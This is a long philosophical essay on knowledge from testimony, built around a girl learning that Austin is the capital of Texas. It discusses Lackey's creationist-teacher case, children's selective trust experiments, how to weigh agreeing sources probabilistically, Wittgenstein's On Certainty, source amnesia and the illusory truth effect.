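Van Cleve accepts the consequence and denies the third premise. He says that small children go through a phase of believing nearly everything without reason, and that their beliefs are justified only in the sense that they are useful. This is consistent, but few parents would accept its implication that a child who avoids the stove because her father said it was hot has no epistemic justification for believing it is hot.

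Fricker's 1994 paper describes the condition of such children as simple trust. The child believes whatever a speaker seriously asserts and cannot yet conceive that it might be false. If knowledge requires the ability to defend a belief, as Fricker thinks, simple trust cannot yield it. A year later she proposed that adults need positive reasons to believe a speaker, but children who are still developing do not. This allows a three-year-old to know something by being told it, but it raises a puzzle. A belief that needed no supporting reasons at three seems to need them at ten, though the only change is that the child has learned that people lie. Fricker could answer that the child has also learned how to judge speakers and ought to use that ability.

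Shogenji rejects the second premise instead. To understand her father, the child must have noticed that he says "dog" when there are dogs around. The observations that teach her the word are also evidence that he tends to speak truly. This answer works well for statements about dogs but less well for statements about a grandmother's travel plans, for the reason shown by Graham's example of an honest but forgetful community.

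Lackey argues that if small children refute reductionism, they should refute non-reductionism too. Reductionism requires hearers to have reasons for believing what they are told, and small children cannot meet that demand. Non-reductionism lets hearers believe unless they have reason to doubt, but a child who cannot appreciate a reason for believing something presumably cannot appreciate a reason for doubting it either. One reply is that a child can be without reasons for doubt even if she could not recognise one. Lackey finds this unconvincing, because a child who meets enough evidence against a belief does seem to lose her right to it. Goldberg suggests that parents watch for reasons to doubt on the child's behalf. They keep unreliable people away and correct mistakes, so part of what makes the child's belief knowledge is other people's thinking.

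This is also a problem for the assurance view. Edward Hinchman's version requires the hearer to recognise that the speaker intends her to recognise an intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, children generally cannot do this until they are five or six.

The objection succeeds against any view that requires hearers of all ages to have evidence about speakers. It is much weaker against a reductionist who requires this only of people who understand that speakers can be wrong, as a normal nine-year-old does.

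### Whether a speaker can pass on what she does not know

So far the teacher has known what she taught. Many philosophers hold that a hearer can learn only what the speaker already knows, because nobody can pass on knowledge they lack. They compare testimony to memory, since a person can remember only what she already knew. Lackey (1999), in *Testimonial knowledge and transmission*, distinguishes a strong form of this thesis, in which every speaker in a chain of reports must know the fact, from a weak form, in which at least the first speaker must.

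Her best-known case against the strong form concerns a teacher called Stella, and Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, quote the 2008 version in full. Stella is a devout creationist who teaches fourth grade. She recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly favours evolution, but her faith does not rest on evidence, and she does not want to impose it on her pupils. She thinks a teacher should present what the evidence best supports. After consulting reliable sources, she tells the class that modern *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. Lackey argues:

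1. The pupils come to know this from Stella's testimony.
2. Stella does not believe it, and therefore does not know it.
3. So a hearer can gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it.

A geography teacher could be in Stella's position. Suppose a dream convinces him that the government of Texas has secretly moved to Waco, but he thinks he has a duty to teach what the reference books say. He tells the class that the capital is Austin, and they seem to learn this as well as any other class does.

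Audi doubts the first premise. A teacher who will say whatever the job requires would have taught a falsehood if the school had required it, so pupils who rely on her word alone do not gain knowledge. If they also have reason to think that their school teaches only what is true, they may know, but not from testimony alone. Graham replies that this would rule out almost all classroom learning, which is supposed to be the standard example of learning from testimony. Audi's worry also applies to some teachers more than others. Stella chose her lesson because of the evidence, and the geography teacher follows the reference books, so neither would easily have taught a falsehood.

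Sebastian Kletzl questions whether Stella asserts the claim in her own name. A lecturer on Plato may say "the soul is immortal" when she means that Plato says so, and Stella likewise means "according to the biologists". She does know what the biologists say. Carter and Nickel reply that pupils in a science lesson assume the teacher is describing the world, and that Stella knows this and doesn't correct them.

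Paul Faulkner accepts the case and defends only the weak form, which requires that someone earlier in the chain know. On his view, the biologists know how humans evolved, and their knowledge reaches the pupils through a teacher who lacks it. This seems right about Stella, so a counterexample to the weak form needs a case in which nobody earlier in the chain knew either. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, describe Graham's case of a creationist teacher who has mastered the fossil record. He finds a fossil on a school trip, correctly identifies the creature as extinct and tells the children that it lived on that spot millions of years ago. He does not believe this himself, because he thinks the earth is younger than that. The children are the first to know, if anyone is. Carter and Nickel worry that this teacher is not a working scientist, so they offer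 a case in which a physicist observes a particle that he believes, on religious grounds, cannot exist. The referees who repeat the experiment share his faith, and so does the teacher who reports the published result to a class.

Burge now answers that in such cases the chain as a whole has the knowledge, with different people supplying different parts. Large scientific collaborations do seem to work like this. Carter and Nickel suspect that he is defending the thesis no matter what the objection. People learn the temperature from thermometers that display it in words, and nobody insists that the thermometer knows it. In a similar example from Christopher Green, an automated call from a credit card company warns a customer of suspicious activity on her account. She can plainly learn something from the call. Philosophers who reserve "testimony" for the acts of conscious speakers would deny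 that she learned it from testimony, but she did in the broad sense, which covers maps and road signs.

Lackey concludes that learning from a speaker depends on whether the speaker's statements are reliable. This also explains why a speaker's knowledge is not always enough. The brother who used to invent capitals may know the capital of Texas and tell his sister the truth. But he would have said "Houston" just as readily if it had amused him, so she does not come to know the capital by believing him.

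### Where the reports about Austin begin

Michael Dummett, who defended the weak form, held that people can't know a fact through a chain of testimony unless the first person in the chain knew it. The obvious model for that first person is an eyewitness. News of a volcanic eruption may pass through a hundred people, but it starts with someone who saw the eruption.

Reports that Austin is the capital of Texas originate in a declaration, not an observation. The teacher relied on a textbook, whose author relied on a reference work, and the information traces back through printed copies to section 58 of the constitution of 1876. The delegates who wrote that section were not reporting something they had seen, and they did not have to believe it. A delegate who privately thought the whole constitution invalid would still have helped to make Austin the seat of government by voting for it. Unlike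 Stella's disbelief, which raises a real question about what her pupils can learn, disbelief among the people who make a declaration does not affect what others can learn from it, provided that the declaration takes effect.

The first person who knew that section 58 was in force had to know that Texans had approved the constitution, and nobody watched them all vote. Officials counted the ballots locally and sent in the totals, so even this person relied on testimony. Texans already knew that Austin was the capital, but that knowledge went back to the votes of 1872 and 1850, whose results were also known through testimony. In the version of the weak form that Carter and Nickel discuss, the first speaker must know the fact without relying on testimony. For Austin there may never have been such a speaker. Burge's idea that a group can hold knowledge in pieces fits this case better, since the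 delegates knew the wording and officials in each county knew their own count.

None of this makes the girl's belief less secure than one that goes back to an eyewitness. Locke thought that a report loses force each time someone repeats it. That is a sensible worry about an eruption, which nobody can go back and see, but anyone can still look up section 58. The danger is that the original declaration may fail, as Oklahoma's vote of June 1910 did. A pupil told by an honest eyewitness of that vote that Oklahoma City was now the capital would have formed a false belief.

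### What the girl knows after the lesson

In the lesson as first described, the teacher knows the capital and says it honestly, and the girl understands her. Only Locke flatly denies that the girl now knows the capital. Hume would let her treat the answer as probable to the degree that her experience of teachers supports, though a strict follower might say that a nine-year-old has too little experience to be justified. Reid would say she knows at once, because people trust each other by nature and she had no reason not to. Coady and Burge agree that she needs no inference from past cases. Burge requires only that she understood an assertion and had no stronger reason to doubt it. Fricker would ask whether the girl realises that teachers can be wrong and could say why this one probably isn't, which most nine-year-olds could do. Moran would say that the girl accepted the teacher's assurance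 that the answer was true.

The verdicts differ more if there is no teacher. Suppose the girl finds a slip of paper on the corridor floor that reads "Austin is the capital of Texas", with no sign of who wrote it or why. Burge's principle entitles her to believe it, and Reid's natural trust would probably lead her to. Fricker would tell her to find out more first, because the slip might be a wrong answer from somebody's quiz. On Moran's account, she has no speaker to believe. Fricker seems to be right here, because the girl can no longer rely on what she knew about her teacher. This is some evidence that such knowledge supported her belief in the classroom, even though she never thought about it.

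Suppose instead that the teacher has forgotten the capital of Texas, doesn't want to admit it and guesses "Austin". The girl has the same reasons for believing her as before, and has been just as careful. But she does not know the capital, because the teacher could easily have guessed "Houston", and the girl would have written that down just as confidently. She can't tell from the lesson whether the teacher knows the answer or is guessing, so she would have to consult another source to find out.

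## How people check what they are told

The girl cannot see for herself that Austin is the capital, but she can test her teacher's report indirectly. She can consider how often the teacher has been right about things she could check, and she can compare the report with other sources. As an adult, she can also ask whether she would have heard if the capital had moved.

### Speakers with a record

Children notice mistakes by sixteen months. At that age, nearly all of them will supply the right word at least once if an adult misnames a set of objects, for instance by calling a ball a duck. Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, asked whether slightly older children also draw conclusions about the speaker. Three- and four-year-olds watched one person name familiar objects correctly and another name them incorrectly. Both people then named objects the children had never seen.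 Children who could consistently say which speaker had been right or wrong preferred the accurate speaker's names for the new objects, while the others trusted both speakers equally.

None of the children could check the new names, so they had to reason from what they could check. Hume thought hearers do much the same, but the children did it for one speaker at a time. Pasquini and colleagues (2007) made the task harder by letting the better speaker make mistakes too. Three-year-olds could then no longer choose between the speakers, as if a single error were enough to make someone unreliable, while four-year-olds still preferred the speaker who was right more often.

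People weigh a speaker's record of accuracy against other reasons for trust. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, gave 61 children aged three to five conflicting information from a teacher they knew and one they didn't, and every age group began by trusting the familiar teacher. Children can lose this preference if the familiar person proves less accurate. Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020) pooled many such experiments and found that older preschoolers gave more weight to what a speaker seemed to know than to social traits such as familiarity.

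The girl's classroom is a harder case than these experiments because she has only one teacher, whom nobody contradicts and who doesn't make obvious mistakes such as calling a ball a duck. Naming household objects correctly is also weak evidence that the teacher knows geography. The girl would do better to remember what the teacher said about rivers, which she could at least compare with a map.

### Following the majority

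Children can't judge speakers by their record when all of them are strangers. *Going With the Flow* (Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris, 2009) tested whether children then side with the majority. Sixteen three-year-olds and sixteen four-year-olds watched films of four women with three odd objects in front of them, such as a rubber squeegee, a knee pad and a paint roller. A voice said "Show me the modi", and three of the women pointed to the knee pad while the fourth pointed to the paint roller. Over four rounds with different objects, a child choosing at random would have sided with the majority 1.33 times on average, but the three-year-olds did so 2.69 times and the four-year-olds 2.81 times.

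To test whether the children were only following the larger number of pointing hands, the researchers repeated the experiment with 33 other children. Two women pointed to one object, and a third pointed to another with both hands. The children still preferred the majority's object, choosing it on average 2.53 times out of four at age three and 3.19 times at age four.

In the second part of both experiments, only the dissenter and one woman from the majority remained, and they gave rival names for new objects. The children answered eleven questions about whom to ask, whose name to accept and who was better at naming things. They favoured the woman from the majority about seven times, compared with five and a half expected by chance. The preference was real but not strong, and it comes from a small group of mostly White children at preschools in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Faculti's *children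 lose trust in a consensus composed of outgroup members* reports that later studies with 136 European American and Taiwanese children aged four to seven also found a preference for consensus. Its title indicates that children's trust also depends on who makes up the consensus.

Majority opinion is a good guide to what things are called. If everyone calls the knee pad a modi, then "modi" is its name, and anyone who disagrees is wrong about the language. Facts about germs or rivers do not depend on what most people say. Austin's status falls in between, because Texans' acceptance of their constitution helps to make it the capital, but a majority of four strangers in a film does not.

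Majorities have less influence on what children believe about things they can see for themselves. Lane (2018) describes an experiment in which three adults claimed that the shortest of several lines was the longest. Most three-year-olds ignored them and chose the longest line. In another study, children saw an object go into an opaque box, and two people then looked inside and said it was a different colour. The three-year-olds reported the colour they had seen.

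### Surprising labels

Children are more willing to give up an expectation than a belief about something in plain view. In *Looks Aren't Everything*, Jaswal and Markman (2007) told two-year-olds that an animal or artefact which looked like one familiar kind of thing was really another. The 56 children were receptive to the surprising labels and drew further conclusions from them.

Preschoolers are more critical, but they consider how the speaker behaves. When the psychologist Vikram Jaswal called a key-like object a spoon, many children corrected him, according to HealthDay's *Preschoolers Are Hip to Adult Errors*. They were much less likely to accept the label if he was rummaging in a box and looking away as he said it. If he first told them that they were not going to believe this, acceptance doubled to about 87 per cent. The warning showed that he had noticed how odd the label was and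 meant it anyway. Corriveau and Harris (2010) report that the same warning made four-year-olds generally as deferential as younger children.

Children can defer too much to what they are told. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (Jaswal and colleagues, 2010), an experimenter hid a sticker in one of two places, then misled three-year-olds by either telling them it was in the other place or marking that place with an arrow. All the children looked there first. Those who saw the arrow soon learned to look in the other place, but those who heard the false statement kept believing it. Since the same adult deceived both groups, the difference seems to come from a special trust in speech rather than a general trust in people. Plate, Shutts and colleagues (2021) describe such cases as testimony bias, in which children rely so much on others that they discount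 their own observations.

Jaswal (2010), in *Believing What You're Told*, found that 30-month-old children repeatedly believed a speaker over what they had just seen. They were more sceptical if they could see that the statement was wrong while she was making it, or if they had first collected evidence for their own belief. This fits Lane's account of the three lines fairly well, since those children could see the lines while the adults were talking. The result with the coloured object in the box fits less well, because those children relied on memory and still resisted two speakers. This may be because the children in the two studies differed in age by at least six months, or because remembering a colour is different from working out where something went.

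Believing a surprising label is often sensible, because appearances can mislead. A child who went only by looks would go on thinking that whales are fish. Adults have the same reason to believe a Dutch friend who says that the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam, even though parliament and the ministries are in The Hague.

### Germs and other invisible things

Children learn about many things that they cannot check by looking. Paul Harris and Melissa Koenig (2006) reviewed research on how children learn about such things, including germs, the shape of the Earth and the brain's role in thinking. A child cannot observe that a germ caused her cold, so she has to take somebody's word for it, and by the time she starts school she usually does so without hesitation.

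Children are somewhat surer that germs exist than that God does, although they can see neither. Harris was not sure why, but he suggested in Live Science's *How Children Learn About God and Science* that it may be because adults talk about germs and body organs matter-of-factly. *Beliefs about Unobservable Scientific and Religious Entities* examined this possibility with 25 American parents and their children, aged five to seven. Parents and children separately rated how confident they were that various unseen things existed, then talked about them together. Both were more confident about things like germs than about things like angels.

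Ma, Payir and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scientific and religious beliefs are primarily shaped by testimony* that differences in what people hear from others, rather than in what they experience directly, can explain why confidence varies between science and religion and between cultures. For example, someone who gets out of breath and feels short of oxygen has already heard from others that oxygen is what she lacks, so direct experience alone doesn't explain why people are surer of oxygen than of God.

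If Ma and colleagues are right, children learn from a speaker's manner how much doubt a subject deserves. People say "Austin is the capital of Texas" and hardly ever "I believe that it is", so a child correctly learns that the matter is settled. But people can speak just as casually about things that don't exist. A child whose neighbours mention spirits in the well in the same tone as the price of bread would probably become sure that the spirits exist. The account explains where a child's confidence comes from but leaves open whether it is justified.

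### How vigilant adults are

Adults know far more than children, so they have more to check a new report against. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue that people have evolved mental mechanisms for checking what they are told. If hearers believed everything, speakers would exploit them, and hearers would eventually do better not to listen. Since people still listen, they must have some protection against false reports. The paper compares this vigilance to walking down a busy street, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide and rarely think about it, but notice at once when somebody swerves.

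On this account, vigilant hearers consider whether the speaker is competent and means well, and they compare what the speaker says with what they already believe. The children who distrusted the inaccurate speaker were judging the source, and those who protested that the spoon was a key were judging the content.

Critics reply that adults are poor at spotting falsehood. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments on more than 24,000 people and found that they distinguished lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. Michaelian used research of this kind to defend gullibility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also names Joseph Shieber among the philosophers who cite it against reductionism. In a 2013 paper, Michaelian suggested that testimony is reliable mainly because speakers are honest, and that hearers contribute little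 to its reliability.

Sperber replied in the same year that speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant. A liar whose friends later discover the truth loses their trust, so he has a reason to be honest even if nobody can read his face. Subjects in most lie-detection experiments watch a stranger for a minute or two and never learn anything else about him, so they cannot use the method that worked for the three-year-olds. Sperber's reply is good for friends and colleagues, who meet again, but weaker for a passer-by who gives a traveller directions and will probably never hear from the traveller again.

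Lie detection hardly matters for state capitals, because almost nobody lies about them. A person who names the wrong capital is usually sincere, so his face will not show the mistake. Checking the content works only for hearers who already know something relevant. A woman who knows that Chicago is in Illinois will reject it as the capital of Texas. But if she hears "Houston" before anyone has told her about Austin, she knows nothing that contradicts it, and if she assumes that capitals are usually large cities, Houston will seem more plausible than Austin.

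### Agreement between sources

If a listener finds no reason for doubt in the speaker's record or in the claim itself, she can ask someone else. How much the second answer adds depends on how the two sources got their answers.

A pupil remembers only that the capital of Texas is Austin, Houston or Dallas, and she considers them equally likely. Her sources name the right city 90 per cent of the time. When they are wrong, they name each of the other two equally often, so each wrong city has a 5 per cent chance. The first source says Austin. There was a 0.90 chance of this report if Austin is the capital, a 0.05 chance if Houston is and a 0.05 chance if Dallas is. Since the three cities started level, the probability of Austin is its share of the total:

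0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.90

A second source, which reached its answer independently, also says Austin. To find the chance of getting both reports, the pupil multiplies the chances of each:

0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.994

A third independent report for Austin gives:

0.729 ÷ (0.729 + 0.000125 + 0.000125) ≈ 0.9997

Sources that make mistakes independently seldom name the same wrong city, so the chance that she is wrong has fallen from one in ten to about one in 160 and then to about one in 2,900, even though no single source is more reliable than before.

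Disagreement matters just as much. If the second source had said Houston, Austin and Houston would each have a probability of about 0.49, with the small remainder for Dallas. A third report for Austin would raise its probability to 0.94. The children in the modi experiments faced a similar choice among three objects. If each woman had independently been right nine times in ten, a majority of two to one would have made the knee pad 94 per cent likely, and a majority of three to one more than 99 per cent. But the children did not know how reliable the women were or whether the women had agreed beforehand where to point.

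### Copies of one textbook

Suppose that the second and third sources both took their answer from the first. Once the first has said Austin, the others will say Austin too, whichever city is the capital. Because their reports are equally likely in all three cases, the probability stays at 0.90, and a hundred more copies would not change it. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

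Most real sources fall somewhere between perfect copies and fully independent reports. If the second source is equally likely to have copied the first or done its own research, two reports for Austin give a probability of about 0.94, which is higher than for one report but well below the 0.994 for two independent reports. A reader usually doesn't know how likely copying is, so she can't say exactly how much the second report should raise her confidence.

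For school geography, copying is very likely. Textbook writers take the list of capitals from a reference work or an earlier textbook, because they aren't paid to contact fifty state governments. Quiz writers use the textbooks, and many websites copy Wikipedia, whose editors cite reference works and newspapers. A search for the capital of Texas returns thousands of pages, but probably very few of the people who wrote them looked at an official document first. The same difficulty arises for language models, which train on many copies of the same reports.

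Sources can also copy from each other in a circle. *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* (Eric Randall, 2014) describes how a student added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon. Newspapers picked up the nickname, and the article could then cite a newspaper as support. A careful reader who followed the footnote would have found what looked like a second source. Because the invention was only a name, it became partly true when people began to use it.

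Sources that never copied each other can still make the same mistake. If you ask ten people in different countries for the capital of Australia, several may say Sydney instead of Canberra, because they have heard more about Sydney. The calculation above assumed that errors are spread evenly across the wrong cities, but real errors tend to concentrate on one, usually the largest. Two people who agree on a country's largest city therefore confirm each other less than two people who agree on a small one. Agreement on Austin is slightly stronger evidence for this reason, since someone guessing the capital of Texas would be more likely to say Houston.

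All correct reports about Austin go back to section 58 of the constitution. That shared origin does no harm, because errors enter only later, when people copy, print and remember. Two atlases whose editors consulted the constitution separately would be independent enough for a reader to check one against the other, because a printer's error in one would not appear in the other. The pupil whose atlas had a shifted column of capitals would not find the mistake by checking another copy of the same edition, but might find it by checking an atlas from a different publisher.

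Sources of different kinds help still more. A reporter who files a story from the Texas legislature puts "Austin" at the top because she is there, not because she learned it from a schoolbook. A company that wants a permit sends its application to Austin, and somebody would complain if the address were wrong. An adult has met hundreds of such signs, and together they probably support the woman's belief more than all the quiz books she has read.

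### If the capital had moved

The woman may have learned the capital thirty years ago. However many independent sources agreed then, they could tell her only what the capital was at the time. Yet she has some evidence that it is still Austin, namely that nobody has told her otherwise. Sanford Goldberg (2011) analyses such reasoning in *If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now*. Applied to Texas, it runs as follows:

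1. If Texas had moved its capital, journalists would have found out and reported it.
2. There has been enough time for such a report to reach her.
3. She follows the news, or talks to people who do, so it would have reached her.
4. She has heard nothing of the kind.
5. So Texas has probably not moved its capital.

She depends on other people as much as when she believes a report, because her conclusion is only as reliable as their habit of finding things out and passing them on. But this is not testimony in the ordinary sense, since nobody has told her anything.

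The strength of the conclusion depends almost entirely on the third step. Suppose that, before she considers the silence, the chance that the capital has moved since her schooldays is one in a thousand. If the probability that she would have heard of a move is 99 per cent, the silence reduces that chance to about one in 100,000. If the probability is only 10 per cent, the silence reduces the chance only slightly, to about one in 1,100.

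Americans would certainly hear if Texas moved its government to Houston. But Burundi moved its political capital from Bujumbura to Gitega in early 2019, and many Europeans who learned "Bujumbura" at school have not heard about the move. They would be wrong to reason, as the woman does, that they would have heard of a change, because the newspapers they read seldom cover Burundi. This reasoning also fails for events of the last few hours, for people who have spent the winter at an Antarctic station, and in countries where the government decides what journalists may print. It can fail even for some changes in Texas. If Cain's proposed amendment and the bill for a District of Austin had both succeeded, the legal seat of government would have changed in a way that few people outside the state would have noticed.

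Hearing no news of a change also does not correct a mistake made at the start. If the woman's teacher had told her that the capital was Houston, she might have gone years without being corrected, because news organisations report changes and would not report that Austin is still the capital of Texas. She would more likely have discovered the error by accident, from a dateline or from somebody who laughed at her answer.

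### Wittgenstein and the geography book

All of these checks rest on other assumptions. When the woman compares two atlases, she assumes that publishers try to print what is true. When she treats the lack of contrary reports as evidence, she assumes that there are newspapers and that they work roughly as she thinks. She learned most of this from other people too. Wittgenstein worked on this problem in the last eighteen months of his life, and his notes were published in 1969 as *On Certainty*. He writes that he believes geographical, chemical and historical facts because people pass them on to him in a certain manner, and that this is how one learns the sciences. In his example, someone who has looked up the height of Mont Blanc on a map says that he knows it.

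He also asks why he generally accepts what he finds in geography textbooks. The natural answer is that people have confirmed these facts a hundred times over, but he then asks how he knows that. He concludes that his picture of the world is the background against which he tells true from false, and that he did not acquire it by satisfying himself that it was correct.

He bases this picture on childhood, writing that "the child learns by believing the adult" and that "doubt comes after belief." The experiments on two-year-olds who accept surprising labels broadly support him. He adds that a child learns facts from other people first, and learns much later that some informants are reliable and others are not. The order seems right, since a child has to know what a ball is before she can notice that somebody has named it wrongly. "Much later" is doubtful, because many children can tell good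 informants from bad ones at three or four, before most of them have heard of Texas.

If a friend insisted that the capital of Texas was Houston, not Austin, the woman would know to look it up. Wittgenstein was more interested in deeper beliefs that cannot be looked up, such as that the earth existed long before one's birth or that books of geography are not all forgeries. He compares them to hinges, which must stay in place for the door to turn. A person who seriously doubted that any atlas could be trusted would no longer have a way of checking anything, so her doubt would not make her a more careful geographer.

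According to Wittgenstein, a belief gets most of its support from the beliefs around it, and premises and conclusions in the system support each other. This suggests a coherence theory, on which beliefs are justified by how well they fit together and need no foundation outside the system. The standard objection is that fiction can also be coherent. Tolkien's maps, appendices and stories all give Minas Tirith as the chief city of Gondor, a country he invented.

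The earlier calculation shows the same difficulty. If sources know nothing and name one of the three cities at random, each has a one-in-three chance of saying Austin, whichever city is the capital. The probability that Austin is the capital therefore stays at one in three, even after fifty such reports agree. The philosopher C. I. Lewis made the general point in 1946 that matching reports from independent witnesses can make a story highly probable only if each report has some credibility to begin with.

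A coherentist can reply that fifty guessers would almost never agree, so their agreement shows that they were not guessing. This is correct, but it assumes that they might have had some access to the facts. If the only alternative to guessing is that they copied from each other, their agreement shows that they copied. Laurence BonJour, a leading defender of the coherence theory, accepted in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) that a system of beliefs about the world must give observation a role, and he later abandoned the theory.

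Susan Haack's crossword analogy suggests a position between the two. In *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993), she compares experience to the clues and a person's other beliefs to the entries already filled in. A solver can have good support for an entry whose clue she doesn't understand if enough crossing words fit and she has solved the clues for some of them. But a grid filled in without any clues could be consistent and completely wrong. For most people, "Austin" is like an entry whose clue they don't understand, because they have no experience of Texas. It still fits with news reports, addresses and airline timetables, and some of these fit with things they have seen, such as a letter that arrived or a plane that landed at the destination on the ticket.

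Non-reductionists may object that a hearer is entitled to believe her teacher without knowing about any of this. They may be right, but their view concerns what the hearer needs to be justified, and the reports still need a connection to the world for her trust to lead her to the truth. In the case of Austin, that connection included a clerk counting ballots in 1876, a printer reading the proofs of a constitution and an editor looking up section 58. They were all looking at documents, and nobody at any stage saw that the city is the capital.

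## Knowing a fact after forgetting its source

A woman learned from her teacher at age nine that Austin is the capital of Texas. She still recalls the answer at once, but she has forgotten the lesson and nearly all the datelines and quiz questions that later confirmed what the teacher said. She can no longer cite the teacher's word, whatever support it gave her belief when she was a child.

### Facts and episodes

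In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished two kinds of long-term memory. Semantic memory holds general knowledge, such as the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas or that lemons are sour. Episodic memory holds events from a person's own life, with their time and place, such as the afternoon when a teacher dropped the classroom globe. A person remembers the dropped globe by mentally returning to the scene, but can name the capital of Texas without returning to any past event.

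On the evening after the lesson, the girl could have told her parents both what the capital was and who had said so. Every later mention of Austin reinforced the fact, but hardly any reminded her of the lesson. These mentions came from different people in different places, so no single occasion stands out. Martin Conway and colleagues (1997) saw a similar change in psychology students. Soon after a lecture course, the better students often remembered the occasion when they learned an answer, but months later they mostly just knew it.

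Some people learn facts at school despite having very little episodic memory, the memory of events they have experienced. Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues (1997) described three young people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. One was injured at birth, one at about age four and one at nine. They could not reliably say what they had done that day, but they attended ordinary schools and had low-average to average factual knowledge. Critics pointed out that the three may have kept a little episodic memory, which may have helped them learn.

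### Patients who kept the answer

In 1911 the psychologist Édouard Claparède read a story to a woman with severe amnesia. A few minutes later she could recall details of it, but she denied that anyone had read her a story and said the details had merely crossed her mind.

In *Retrieval without Recollection*, Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984) studied this effect in eight patients with severe memory disorders. A man and a woman sat at opposite ends of a table and asked each patient questions about famous and fictitious people. When the patient could not answer, the questioner gave the answer, for instance that Bob Hope's father was a fireman. The researchers had invented these facts, so a patient who later knew one must have learned it at that table. Each question came up again after one or four others.

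The patients recalled about 30 per cent of the answers. In 39 per cent of those cases, they did not realise that either questioner had told them. Usually they said they had guessed or worked it out, but one woman who recalled that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats said she had read it in a newspaper.

Twenty-four students then heard 54 invented facts from two experimenters. Half the students took the test after twenty minutes and half after a week. Those who waited a week recalled 31 per cent of the facts, about as much as the patients, so the two groups could be compared fairly. These students credited only 6 per cent of the recalled facts to a source outside the experiment, although they named the wrong experimenter for another 36 per cent. Weak memory alone therefore doesn't explain why the patients forgot the source so often. The patients who forgot it most often also tended to do badly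 on tests sensitive to frontal lobe damage. Schacter and colleagues advise caution about this link, which they noticed only afterwards and in only eight people.

The woman has had thirty years to forget, rather than a week. Schacter and colleagues accept that healthy people might forget the whole episode of learning a fact over months or years, and ask their readers whether they remember who first told them that George Washington was the first president. The researchers also asked the patients easy questions, such as which sport Babe Ruth played. Every patient answered correctly and named a source such as school, television or newspapers. The patients can hardly have remembered learning these facts, and probably inferred the source from the kind of fact. The woman is probably doing the same when she supposes that she learned "Austin" at school.

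### Children who have always known

Someone who can't say where she learned a fact may never have noticed the source. Taylor, Esbensen and Bennett (1994) taught four- and five-year-olds new facts, such as that a tiger's stripes help hide it, and then asked whether they had just learned them or had known them for a long time. The children tended to say they had known them for a long time and that other children would know them too. The result was the same for facts taught through chemistry demonstrations.

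Five-year-olds said they had not known new colour words before that day but had always known the familiar ones, while four-year-olds failed to make this distinction. In an example from Taylor, a child who learned the word "chartreuse" a minute ago has difficulty saying whether she has known it longer than "green".

Alison Gopnik and Peter Graf (1988) let children find out what was in a drawer by looking, being told or working it out from a clue. Three-year-olds could usually say what was in the drawer but often not how they had found out. Children of this age can already prefer an informant with a good record, so they do pay attention to who says what, but they find it hard to notice a change in their own knowledge. The results may exaggerate this difficulty, because small children also struggle with phrases like "a long time" and do better with some ways of asking than with others.

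### What repetition does

Repeating a statement helps people remember it, but it also makes the statement seem truer. Psychologists call this second effect the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people rate how interesting some statements are, and later judge whether each statement in a mix of old and new ones is true. They call more of the repeated statements true. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth.

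In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised the truth ratings even of statements that contradicted what participants knew. Half of the statements concerned facts that students usually know, and half concerned obscure ones. One false statement was that a sari is the short pleated skirt that Scots wear. A later test confirmed what the participants knew. Researchers had long assumed that knowledge would prevent the effect, so that nobody would come to believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean just from reading it twice.

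Fazio and colleagues also compared two mathematical models of how people judge such statements. In the first, people search their memory and rely on how easy the statement feels only if they find nothing. In the second, people answer "true" straight away if the statement feels easy, and search their memory only if it does not. The second model fitted the results better.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this comparison. Different settings of the first model gave identical predictions, so the data could not show which settings were right. A repaired version did about as well as its rival on seven earlier sets of data. In a new experiment with 198 people, repetition had its smallest effect on very implausible falsehoods (0.17 on a standard scale, where 0.2 counts as small), compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for truths. The model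 that puts knowledge first fitted these new data much better than the other model.

In a second experiment, 126 students read a hint before each statement. Before judging "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", for example, some read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Helpful hints made the students much more accurate, but did not reduce the effect of repetition. Knowledge therefore seems to limit the effect without eliminating it. Someone who knows the capital of Texas and keeps reading that it is Houston might hesitate slightly longer, but a small shift in laboratory judgements doesn't show that she would change her mind.

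The effect matters more for people who know nothing that contradicts a statement. Marsh, Cantor and Brashier (2016) conclude in *Believing that Humans Swallow Spiders in Their Sleep* that the same mental processes produce accurate knowledge and false beliefs. Treating familiar statements as true is sensible where people repeat truths more often than falsehoods, as they do with state capitals. But people cannot tell from familiarity alone whether a statement came from a hundred independent reports or a hundred copies of one textbook.

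### How well people know capitals

Austin is unusually well known. McQuaid (2023), in *Cheyenne Has Low Recall in Online State Capitals Game*, reports results from a Sporcle quiz on US state capitals that about six million people had played since 2020. Players recalled Austin most often and Jefferson City, Missouri, least often. Cheyenne, Wyoming, was the eleventh most forgotten, although 69.6 per cent of players still got it right. People who play such games probably know more capitals than people who don't, so the figures are a better guide to which capitals are easy to recall than to how many Americans know them.

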